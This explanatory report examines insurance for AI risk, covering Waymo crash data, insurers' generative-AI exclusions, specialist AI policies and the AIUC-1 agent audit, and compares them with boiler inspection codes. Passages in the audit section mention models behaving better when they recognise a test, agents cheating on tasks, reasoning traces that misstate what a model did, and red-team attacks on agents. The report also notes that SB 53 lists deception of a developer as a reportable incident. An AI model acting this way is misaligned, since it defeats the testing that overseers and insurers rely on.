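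The Swiss Re and IIHS studies both rely on the mileage Waymo publishes, so they are less independent than they look. This hardly threatens their main result, since Waymo would have had to overstate its miles threefold to eliminate the difference that IIHS found. Relying on Waymo matters more when an insurer has to price freeway driving or the latest version of the software, because that requires miles and incidents broken down by road and version, which only the operator can supply.

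Waymo's good record doesn't show that other companies' driverless cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco and found that Waymo's crashed less often than human-driven Ubers, while those of Cruise, which General Motors owned, crashed much more often. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and in 2024 it accepted a consent order from the federal regulator for not fully reporting the crash. An insurer relying on Cruise's own account would also have had incomplete information.

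An insurer could ask for more than IIHS can, because it could require access to driving logs as a condition of cover. Whether an operator would agree depends on how much it needs the policy. Eleven claims in 25 million miles are a small expense for Waymo's parent, Alphabet, which could pay them itself or set up its own insurance company. Waymo loses customers when it can't use freeways, but a state regulator ordered that restriction, not an insurer.

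## Generative AI losses and the insurers' exclusions

Car insurers could judge Waymo because they already knew how often human drivers cause claims. Insurers have no such baseline for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or code. Nobody knows how many claims a thousand businesses with chatbots should expect in a year, or how many their human staff would have caused in the same jobs. In 2026 dozens of American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies, while a handful of others sold policies designed to cover it. Both changes mainly affect deployers, since frontier developers negotiate their cover separately.

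### What insurers can count so far

Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, counts American lawsuits over generative AI. The total rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to CSIS, and had passed 700 by April 2026, according to The Intelligence Council's *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (2026). That is still fewer than the 1,082 claims that actuaries want, and the cases have little in common. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) puts patent cases at about 12 percent of the total, copyright at 11 percent, and privacy and similar personal claims at 10 percent. Those shares imply roughly 80 copyright cases, many of them against developers.

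Lawsuit counts are also an imperfect measure of losses, because some suits will fail and some complaints are settled quietly before they reach a court. The totals vary with what counts as an AI-related suit. Wolfe Research estimated that consumers filed about 800 such suits against American businesses in 2025 alone, more than Testudo's total for all years.

Public incident databases include harms that nobody sued over. Stanford's AI Index reported 362 incidents in 2025, 55 percent more than the year before. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) describes a tracker at MIT alongside a catalogue of more than 1,700 risks. These databases depend largely on news coverage, and many entries have no monetary figure that an insurer could use. They also don't show how much people used AI. If businesses used it twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55 percent rise in incidents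 would mean that the rate per use had fallen by more than a fifth.

Insurers' own claims files may hold more than either source. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have been paying for AI's mistakes under general liability, professional and cyber policies that never mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". But an insurer may record a suit over a biased hiring tool with its other employment claims, without noting that AI was involved. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that insurers collect little data on whether their customers use AI.

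Those files contain no payments for claims that insurers refused. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* discusses a ruling that insurers had no duty to defend Meta in lawsuits over its social media products. The court held that the harm was not accidental because Meta had deliberately designed the products to maximise engagement. The law firm objects that every manufacturer designs its products deliberately. If other courts follow the ruling, harm from chatbots could fail the sixth condition, that losses be accidental, even when the developers did not intend to hurt anyone.

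Legally required reports cover much rarer events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law lists four kinds:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage;
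- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The last kind is the most useful to an insurer because it is a warning sign that would never appear in a claim. But the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027, so an insurer would have to ask the developer for them. SB 53 also does not count deployers' ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund.

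The cost of such mistakes is as hard to estimate as their number. But CSIS overstates the problem when it concludes that any premium is a guess, because it treats different losses as one kind of failure, a system confidently generating false content. Its examples are a payment of 812 Canadian dollars over Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Criminals used a deepfake to rob Arup, and Anthropic settled over the books it had used for training. An insurer would estimate those losses separately from the cost of a chatbot's mistakes.

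### What an old model's record is worth

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use the same chatbot model, and one in a hundred files a claim each year. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the old model will account for 50 claims, some of which will arrive only after the replacement. Once it has all 50, the insurer can estimate the old model's claim rate to within about 14 percent, using the formula 1/√(number of claims).

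The insurer needs the rate for the new model, though. Call n the number of claims on the old model and τ the typical proportional change in the claim rate from one model to the next. The relative error is then about

√(1/n + τ²).

| Claims on the old model | Error if the rate does not change | Error if it typically changes by 20 percent | Error if it typically changes by 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
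| 100 | 10 percent | 22 percent | 51 percent |
| 1,082 | 3 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | 1 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |

However many claims there are on the old model, they provide no more information about the new model's rate than 1/τ² claims on the new model would. That is 25 claims if the rate typically changes by 20 percent, and four if it changes by 50 percent.

Nobody has measured τ, and it probably differs between kinds of loss. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. That risk depends partly on the model and partly on whether anyone at the firm checks the citations, and a firm's habits can outlast several models. An insurer might therefore learn more from comparing deployers' procedures than from comparing models. Frontier developers are harder to assess this way, because much of the danger comes from new capabilities. In a June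 2026 analysis cited by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot evaluate the newest models because releases are restricted and public tests are outdated.

### How the exclusions spread

New wording can spread quickly in American insurance because most insurers start from the same forms. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts them. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that ISO forms underlie 82 percent of the country's property and casualty policies.

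In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel, arising from generative AI. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes it only for injury and damage from products and completed work. By July ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce content.

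W.R. Berkley had gone further in 2025 with an exclusion for policies covering company directors, professionals and people who manage benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It also removes coverage for claims that a company failed to spot AI-generated content from someone else. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" could let Berkley refuse a claim merely because the person suing asserted that AI was involved.

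More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026. The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* first reported this in April. It found that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to CSIS.

A second count, by the data firm Insuraviews, gave a very different result: regulators had approved just over 41 percent of filings from January 1 to April 21 and rejected less than 1 percent, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. Many of the remaining filings may still have been waiting for a decision, which would explain the difference. Either way, regulators rejected few filings, for reasons that included overly broad wording, a missing definition of generative AI and conflicts with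 new state AI laws.

About 40 percent of the AI exclusions Insuraviews found were in umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of an ordinary policy. Insurers were protecting themselves against very large claims first. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60 percent of the filings, so the market was less unanimous than one might assume from the number of companies that filed.

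Insurers that file an exclusion don't necessarily use it. AIG secured the option but said it had no current plans to use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 exclusion records in force by August, and *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) described the exclusions as already widespread in September. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Cyber policies remain the steadiest source of cover, and some insurers have confirmed that theirs include AI-assisted attacks, Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* reports. Other insurers are capping what they will pay for AI losses.

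CSIS illustrates the insurers' retreat with a table of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight kinds of policy, which marks about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. But CSIS adapted the table from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its exclusions. Many of the gaps are also normal, such as employment cover that does not pay for patent disputes because it was never meant to.

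CSIS also calls insurance the most important regulator of American AI deployment, arguing that many businesses can't take on activities they can't insure. Insurance may become that important if most policies include the exclusions, but so far businesses have widely adopted generative AI with little attention from their insurers.

When an insurer excludes generative AI losses, it no longer has money at stake, so it has no reason to inspect a customer's chatbot or advise on it. The deployer has to pay for the harm, which removes the moral hazard and may make a solvent company more careful. A judgment-proof company has little more reason to be careful, and its victims lose the policy that might have compensated them.

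### Disputes over "arising out of"

ISO's exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and lawyers disagree about how close the connection must be. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that courts usually read the phrase to require only a causal connection, so the exclusion could apply to a claim that barely involves AI. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* adds that AI may not need to be the only cause.

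Policyholder Pulse, a law blog for insurance customers, argues that courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. It cites rulings in the customer's favour where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, or where a lawsuit included both excluded and covered claims.

A ladder maker might use a chatbot to draft its instructions and have an engineer approve them. If a customer falls and sues over both the instructions and a weak rung, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the chatbot's text. The company could reply that the rung would have broken whatever the instructions said, and that its own engineer had approved the text. In many states an insurer must defend the whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered, so the claim about the rung could be enough to make the insurer pay for the company's lawyers.

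The definition of generative AI will cause disputes too. ISO's definition covers any system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of faulty goods, so that one mistake leads to thousands of claims. Most engineers wouldn't call a camera that sorts good parts from bad ones generative AI, but an insurer might argue that it meets the definition because "pass" is a response.

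Fenwick argues that cover usually depends on the kind of legal claim, not on the technology. A biased hiring tool, for instance, leads to an employment claim, whether a person or software chose the candidates. The new exclusions depart from that practice because they depend on the technology. According to Insurance Journal, no leading court case had settled how to interpret them by July 2026. The head of the broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

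These disputes affect safety because AI use is often hard to detect afterwards. EconoFact notes that it may be impossible to prove whether an attacker used AI to write malicious software. Under a broad exclusion, a deployer that keeps careful logs of what its model did may give the insurer a reason not to pay. Lawyers for companies that suffered data breaches had a similar reason to avoid putting safety failures in writing.

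### Who sells cover, and what they ask for

Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Its experts examine a model, agree an error rate with the buyer and base the price on the model's measured errors, a method that suits a technology with few past claims. One version pays the buyer for financial losses if the model does worse than agreed, without a lawsuit.

For example, a lender might insure a tool that reads mortgage documents against an error rate above 2 percent. If the tool misread 3 percent of 100,000 documents and each error above the threshold cost $50, the policy would pay $50,000 for the 1,000 excess errors.

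Testing can replace the missing claims data in this case. If the insurer tested the model on 10,000 sample documents and found 200 errors, it would know the error rate to within about 7 percent of its true value, and it could repeat the test when the developer released a new model. The method works because somebody can check each answer and put a price on a wrong one. It works less well for a chatbot that gives medical or emotional advice, because testers may not agree on what counts as an error and the harm falls on someone else.

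Other insurers cover claims by outsiders:

- Armilla, an agency backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers errors, hallucinations (confident false statements) and breaches of regulations, with limits of up to $25 million.
- Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million and has its own audit standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.
- Testudo began selling cover for lawsuits over generative AI to medium and large deployers in January 2026.
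- CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its existing products in June 2026.
- Hartford Steam Boiler, which now belongs to Munich Re, brought out its own AI policy in 2026.

Some insurers cover only customers they can examine. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber cover in 2024, but mainly for companies that develop and deploy their own models. CSIS notes that this leaves out businesses that use services such as ChatGPT and are least able to inspect the model. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern their AI before agreeing to cover them. This costs far less than testing, but experience with cyber insurance questionnaires shows that such answers can reveal very little.

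These limits also affect how hard an insurer will work on safety. According to Trout, insurers start to give a policy special attention at a limit of about $100 million, and the largest of these limits is half that.

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 business customers in six countries. More than 90 percent said they would value cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. The association calls that willingness surprisingly high and advises caution. More than 60 percent of medium and large businesses believed their existing policies covered generative AI. A company that believes this has little reason to buy a separate policy or accept its conditions.

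The survey also found the strongest demand among businesses that had already suffered severe AI failures. An insurer has to worry that the riskiest businesses will be the first to apply, though those that had failures may have learned from them.

### Berliner's nine criteria

The Geneva Association also judged generative AI against all nine criteria listed by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re. Leung and colleagues shortened his list to six.

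| Criterion | What it requires | The association's concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, chance errors look like built-in faults |
| Maximum possible loss (fails) | Insurers can survive the worst case | One fault could disrupt many users for a long time |
| Average loss (fails) | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and damaged reputations could be costly |
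| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to measure | Data are scarce, but should be sufficient in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry (fails) | The customer does not know much more than the insurer | Customers may neglect their systems, and insurers may not notice |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty may price out small businesses |
| Acceptable limits | Cover is high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
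| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

CSIS gives two different tallies of the results. In its key judgments, it lists loss frequency among three failed criteria and describes the other six as at risk. In its fuller discussion, it replaces loss frequency with average loss as the third failure, and describes five criteria as under strain and one as satisfied. The fuller discussion is correct, because it matches the Geneva Association's own summary, which singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

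The association calls its scoring subjective and intends it as a basis for discussion. The score for average loss is the hardest to defend, because the same report says there are too few past losses to calculate an average. Information asymmetry is an obstacle, but insurers can reduce it by testing and inspecting, as Hartford did with boilers.

The maximum possible loss is harder to limit. A policy limit protects an insurer against a large loss by one customer, but not against thousands of customers claiming at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has warned that one AI provider's mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. If 10,000 deployers each had a valid claim for $1 million, insurers would owe $10 billion, more than a year of American cyber insurance premiums.

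The association also found that traditional AI, which makes predictions or sorts data within a narrow task, meets the criteria fairly well. Berkley's exclusion doesn't distinguish traditional from generative AI, so it removes coverage for risks that insurers already know how to price.

### A first stage or a permanent exit?

Many in the trade regard the exclusions as the normal start of a new line of insurance and point to cyber. The dates CSIS gives suggest that separate cyber policies came before the exclusions, although CSIS describes the opposite sequence. Insurers sold narrow cyber policies with low limits in the late 1990s, before ISO's main cyber exclusions. Munich Re likewise began selling AI cover eight years before ISO's AI exclusions took effect. In both cases, a few specialists were learning to price the risk before the rest of the market moved to exclude it.

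Exclusions can help those specialists. While ordinary policies cover AI without mentioning it, a deployer can get cover without answering any questions about the AI's safety. Once those policies exclude AI, a specialist can require tests and logs before restoring the cover, which gives it some of the leverage that the seventh condition requires. Insuraviews expects some future exclusions to make exceptions for AI use that a customer discloses and an auditor can check. A large deployer could still avoid such demands by setting up a captive insurer, as Fenwick suggests.

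But some exclusions never lead to a new private market. Ordinary policies still exclude nuclear accidents, and the separate cover for them depends on federal law. Insurers are also writing increasingly broad exclusions for the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, and filed 554 of these exclusions in the first months of 2026.

For deployers' ordinary mistakes, the insurers' retreat looks more like the early days of cyber insurance. The losses are mostly accidental, many are small enough to insure, and several companies already cover them. An insurer can also retest a new model much faster than it can collect claims. None of this helps much with a fault that affects thousands of deployers at once. No insurer has yet priced that risk credibly, according to CSIS, which wants the government to cover the worst losses. Insurers may keep selling AI policies with low limits for years without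 taking on much of that risk.

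## Auditing AI agents for insurance: the AIUC-1 standard

Insurers that can't wait for claims data can run tests instead. AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, tests AI agents against its AIUC-1 standard, certifies those that pass and arranges insurance for them. Hartford Steam Boiler combined most of these jobs in the nineteenth century. AIUC's customers are mostly deployers.

### What the standard requires

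Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, founded AIUC with Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang (Goldman 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The investor Nat Friedman led its first funding round, which raised $15 million, and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann took part (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). By September 2026 the company had raised $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

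AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to an international body of financial authorities, discloses that the company has a commercial interest in outside audits. It also reproduces the 51 requirements then in force.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent acting beyond its authority |
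| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outsiders test for hallucinations every three months |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for false answers that cost customers money |
| Society | 2 | Guard against help with biological or nuclear attacks |

Some requirements are much firmer than others. Six call for outside testing at least every three months, but sending high-risk outputs to a human reviewer is optional. Under the last group of requirements, a company may "implement or document" its guardrails against catastrophic misuse. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist called this group the most contentious because a business buying a chatbot rarely worries about such harms. He added that under much of the standard, companies disclose what they do so that a hospital and a retailer can each decide whether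 it is good enough.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. The company must show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have a limit, and that it keeps a record of each one. A tester then tries to make the agent break those rules.

A transaction limit also helps the insurer by capping the loss. If an agent can make at most 30 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and staff would stop a fault within eight hours, one fault can cost at most $48,000 in refunds. AIUC recommends that financial institutions record the largest transaction an agent can make, how fast it can make transactions, and how long people need to detect and reverse a mistake.

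### An audit from start to finish

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, puts the usual length of an audit at four to eight weeks. It runs as follows:

1. The company chooses which agent to certify.
2. AIUC compares the agent's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard.
3. AIUC's staff help the company fix what is missing.
4. AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios based on real incidents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts their number at more than 5,000.
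5. An accredited auditor checks the evidence and writes a report.
6. AIUC reviews the report and issues a certificate.

The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The company being tested pays a yearly fee, which Kvist confirmed ranges from five to six figures. AIUC's largest customer at the time, with thousands of employees, needed only a few hours from its engineers or security staff, while a start-up with two or three people needed help building its safeguards.

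Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that certain attacks succeed up to 25 percent of the time in the first round of tests, and that fixes often cut such rates by 90 percent. Cutting a 25 percent rate to 2.5 percent would greatly reduce the risk from a customer who triggers the weakness once by accident. But if each attempt is independent, an attacker who can keep trying would still have about an even chance of success within 28 attempts and a 92 percent chance within 100.

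The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because companies fix the weaknesses that the tests found. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, cited a study in which human attackers got past every defence once they could adapt to it. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter, but that when to stop testing depends on judgment and what customers will pay for.

### From the certificate to a policy

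AIUC planned to act as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers. The insurers, not AIUC, pay the claims. Dattani explained that they would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so light losses would increase its income and heavy losses would reduce or eliminate it.

Under Dattani's plan, insurers would set prices by using test results to estimate how often a failure occurs and their experience of similar losses, such as data leaks, to estimate what it costs. A policy could also pay an agreed sum as soon as a test showed that the agent had misbehaved, without waiting for a lawsuit. The founders gave no example of a premium or of the discount for a better score.

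Several companies have been through the process:

- ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained a certificate and insurance in February 2026. The policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Munich Re had been insuring the performance of AI models since 2018, so the claim to be first can hold only for agents.
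- Lovable became the first certified platform for coding agents in August, with cover from Lloyd's, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*.
- Ada, which makes customer service agents, appears under AIUC-1 in a public registry, Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Ada*.
- Fin, another customer service agent, also holds a certificate, and its maker explains the scheme to buyers in Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

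One AIUC-1 certificate may have to cover many agents with varied uses. ElevenLabs' platform, for example, powers more than three million agents, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, and its customers use them for work as different as sales and scheduling. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has set up its agent safely. Kvist mentioned experiments with certifying individual deployments, which would be more like inspecting each boiler than approving a boiler maker.

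The pressure to get certified comes mainly from large customers, such as banks, that want outside evidence before they buy an agent. Neely goes further and writes, "An uninsurable agent is an undeployable one." Dattani is more cautious. He thinks nearly every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but he points out that companies have long sold ordinary software without insurance, and he expects insurance to matter most for high-risk uses. If he is right, the seventh condition, insurer leverage, holds only where corporate buyers require insurance as well as the certificate.

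### AIUC's conflicting roles

The most useful outside assessment is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Zeltser, a security executive. He objects that the company being audited decides which agent the audit covers and chooses its own auditor. Auditors may go easy on customers to win repeat business. His larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and got inflated grades.

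Kvist answers that a rating agency lost nothing directly when its ratings were wrong, while AIUC loses income when certified agents cause claims. Hartford's record supports this up to a point, since it combined similar roles without obvious harm to its standards. But Hartford paid for the explosions itself, whereas AIUC's partners pay the claims and AIUC risks its pay and its reputation with them. A company that buys a certificate without a policy pays AIUC a fee and exposes it to no insured loss. AIUC's incentive to keep its standards sound therefore depends on how much of its income comes from insurance, and the founders gave no figure for that.

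AIUC also helps companies repair the agents that it then tests. This may make the agents safer, but it gives AIUC a reason to find that its own repairs worked. Schellman assesses but does not advise. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body does the same kind of audit of policies and controls, but here too AIUC accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, in October 2026. Because the AICPA is an established professional body, its involvement may partly answer Zeltser's earlier criticism that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority.

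There appears to be no independent evidence yet that certified agents cause fewer losses. The 90 percent improvement comes from AIUC's own tests and concerns successful attacks, not claims. Only a handful of companies have announced certificates, far too few for a proper comparison. If 10 percent of uncertified companies made a claim each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also have to allow for selection, because companies that volunteer for an audit were probably more careful to begin with. The same problem made the New England mutuals' low losses hard to interpret.

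### What a boiler inspector could see

AI agents are harder to inspect than boilers. Their flaws are harder to see than corrosion, and it is harder to tell which flaws could cause a failure than to know that a thin boiler plate might burst. An agent is also more likely than a boiler to have changed by the next year's inspection.

AI agents change often. AIUC lists changes that should lead to a fresh assessment, including a new version of the model, new instructions, new tools and wider permissions. A deployer might make several of these in a month, and the developer of the underlying model may make others. AIUC-1 requires each company to assign someone to approve major changes, such as those that shift performance on the company's own tests by 10 percent. But an update released the day after a quarterly test could run for almost three months before AIUC tested the agent again.

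An agent that deals with the public also receives requests that nobody thought to test. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*.

How much an inspector can learn depends on their access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a model questions and reading its answers.

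| Access | What the tester can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Find inputs that make the system fail | Why it failed, and failures that no test set off |
| The deployer's code, settings and logs | Check that safeguards are on, and see what the agent did in real use | How the underlying model works |
| The model's weights | Retrain the model to reveal abilities its safeguards conceal, search systematically for inputs that defeat them, and study its internal activity | What most of that activity means |
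| Training records and staff | Learn whether test questions leaked into training, which behaviour the developer rewarded, and which faults it already knew about | Whatever nobody recorded or will disclose |

An AIUC-1 audit can reach the second row, because its reviewers look at the company's code and internal policies. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the model's developer keeps the weights and training records. AIUC-1 calls for deployers to check their model supplier's security, data handling and legal compliance, but these checks don't show how the model will behave. Even if the deployer cooperates fully, the auditor may only be able to query the underlying model. A deployer that runs a model with downloadable weights could give the auditor more access.

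A model's weights are harder to inspect than a boiler plate, because researchers can interpret only some of what happens inside a large model. A model's written account of its reasoning may not match the steps it took, so it is not a safe substitute. AIUC therefore recommends keeping records of what an agent did: its inputs, the tools it used, the permissions it had and the results. Such records would also help meet the fifth condition, that a claims adjuster can find the cause of a loss.

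### Thousands of tests without an accident

AI agents are easier to test in large numbers than boilers were. Hartford's inspectors could safely find a boiler's weak points by filling it with water under pressure, but they had to visit each boiler to do it. A tester can run thousands of copies of an agent in an afternoon, using simulated customers and a fake payment system so that no real money is at risk.

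By the 3/n rule, 5,000 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.06 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided real use resembled the tests. If the tester divided those runs equally among 50 kinds of failure, each kind would get 100 runs, and the upper limit for each would be 3 percent. More runs would lower these limits at little cost.

Repeated testing can also distinguish models that cheat often from those that rarely do. Suppose a tester runs two models 40 times on each of the same 25 tasks and counts how often each model cheats. If one cheats in 20 of its 1,000 runs and the other in 200, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Car insurers set prices based on much smaller differences between drivers. A deployer could use such results to choose a safer model, and an insurer could make that choice a condition of cover. But 25 tasks would be a small sample of what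 agents do, and some cheating would cost a customer nothing.

A single good result can hide unreliability. A model that always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and gets each of the other 20 right four times in five, would score about 96 percent if asked each question once. If it had to answer a question correctly five times in a row to get credit, its score would fall to about 87 percent. An auditor should therefore ask each question many times and in different words.

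Small error rates matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may take many steps to finish a job. If each step had an independent 3 percent chance of error and the agent never caught its mistakes, it would complete a 20-step job correctly only 54 percent of the time.

### From failure rates to expected losses

A premium needs an expected loss in dollars, and a failure rate is only one part of it. For one kind of failure, the yearly figure is roughly

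N × r × p × c × s.

N is the number of tasks the agent does in a year, r is the share of those tasks that resemble the test, and p is the failure rate on such tasks, which the test measures. The share of failures that lead to a paid claim is c, and the average cost of a claim is s.

Suppose a customer service agent handles a million conversations a year, and one in 1,000 resembles an attack in the test. If the agent fails 2 percent of those, it fails 20 times a year. If one failure in ten leads to a claim of $5,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If one conversation in 100 resembles the attack instead, the expected loss is $100,000. The test result is the same in both cases, so an insurer that knew only the test result could misestimate the expected loss by a factor of ten.

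This is the weak point in Dattani's plan to take frequencies from attack tests, which measure how often an attack succeeds but not how often anyone tries it. The deployer's logs can supply N and help estimate r, though r may rise sharply if attackers learn of a weakness. Insurers already know roughly what a data leak costs, but they have little basis for estimating how many of an agent's wrong answers become claims.

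An insurer could check whether test results predict claims by recording every agent's results when a policy begins and comparing them with the claims it later causes. Car insurers can do this with crash-test ratings. If agents that failed twice as many tests later caused about twice as many claims, the insurer would have good grounds for offering a discount on agents that fail fewer. Data on near misses would help, because they happen more often than claims. AIUC proposes that financial institutions classify near misses in a common way, recording what failed, how long it took to notice and which safeguard prevented the loss.

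Kvist hopes to start with coverage for losses of millions of dollars and move up to tens of billions as insurers gain confidence. Insurers could use frequent small claims to determine c and s for ordinary mistakes by deployers. They would learn much less about rare disasters from those claims, just as ANI learned little about meltdowns from its many small claims over radiation exposure.

The formula also gives only an average, so it doesn't capture the risk that deployers sharing a model could all pass the same tests and then all make claims at once. AIUC itself warns of a similar problem, that reliance on a few testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

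## Written safety codes: the boiler code and the EU code of practice for AI

Testing can show an insurer that an AI system fails, but the insurer still has to tell its customer what to change. AIUC-1 is one company's attempt to write such instructions for AI agents. Boiler inspectors eventually had firmer guidance in a national code, which included a formula for how much pressure a boiler could safely hold. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now gives frontier developers a written code too. It sets out how a careful developer should manage risk, but it has no equivalent of the boiler formula.

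### How engineers wrote the boiler code

After the 1905 explosion at Brockton, Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The early rules were brief. They limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

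ASME published a method for testing boilers in 1884, but its first attempts to standardise how companies built and ran them were less successful. In 1911 its president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a national code. The volunteers who wrote it came from manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies, according to Invention & Technology. Their chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME published their work as the 114-page *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914), and the code followed in 1915. ASME could not force anyone to obey the code, but most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law, and insurers' inspectors did much of the checking.

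### The rule for allowed pressure

The rule for a boiler's cylindrical shell fits on one line:

P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS).

P is the highest pressure the owner may use. TS is the plate's tensile strength, meaning the pull per square inch that tears it, and t is the plate's thickness. E is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, meaning its strength as a share of solid plate's. R is the inside radius of the shell, and FS is a safety factor. The Iowa Legislature (2025) still publishes this formula for power boilers installed before July 1983.

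Take a shell with a radius of 36 inches, made of half-inch plate with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi. If the joint is 80 percent as strong as the plate and the safety factor is 5, the allowed pressure is

(55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (36 × 5) = 22,000 / 180, or about 122 psi.

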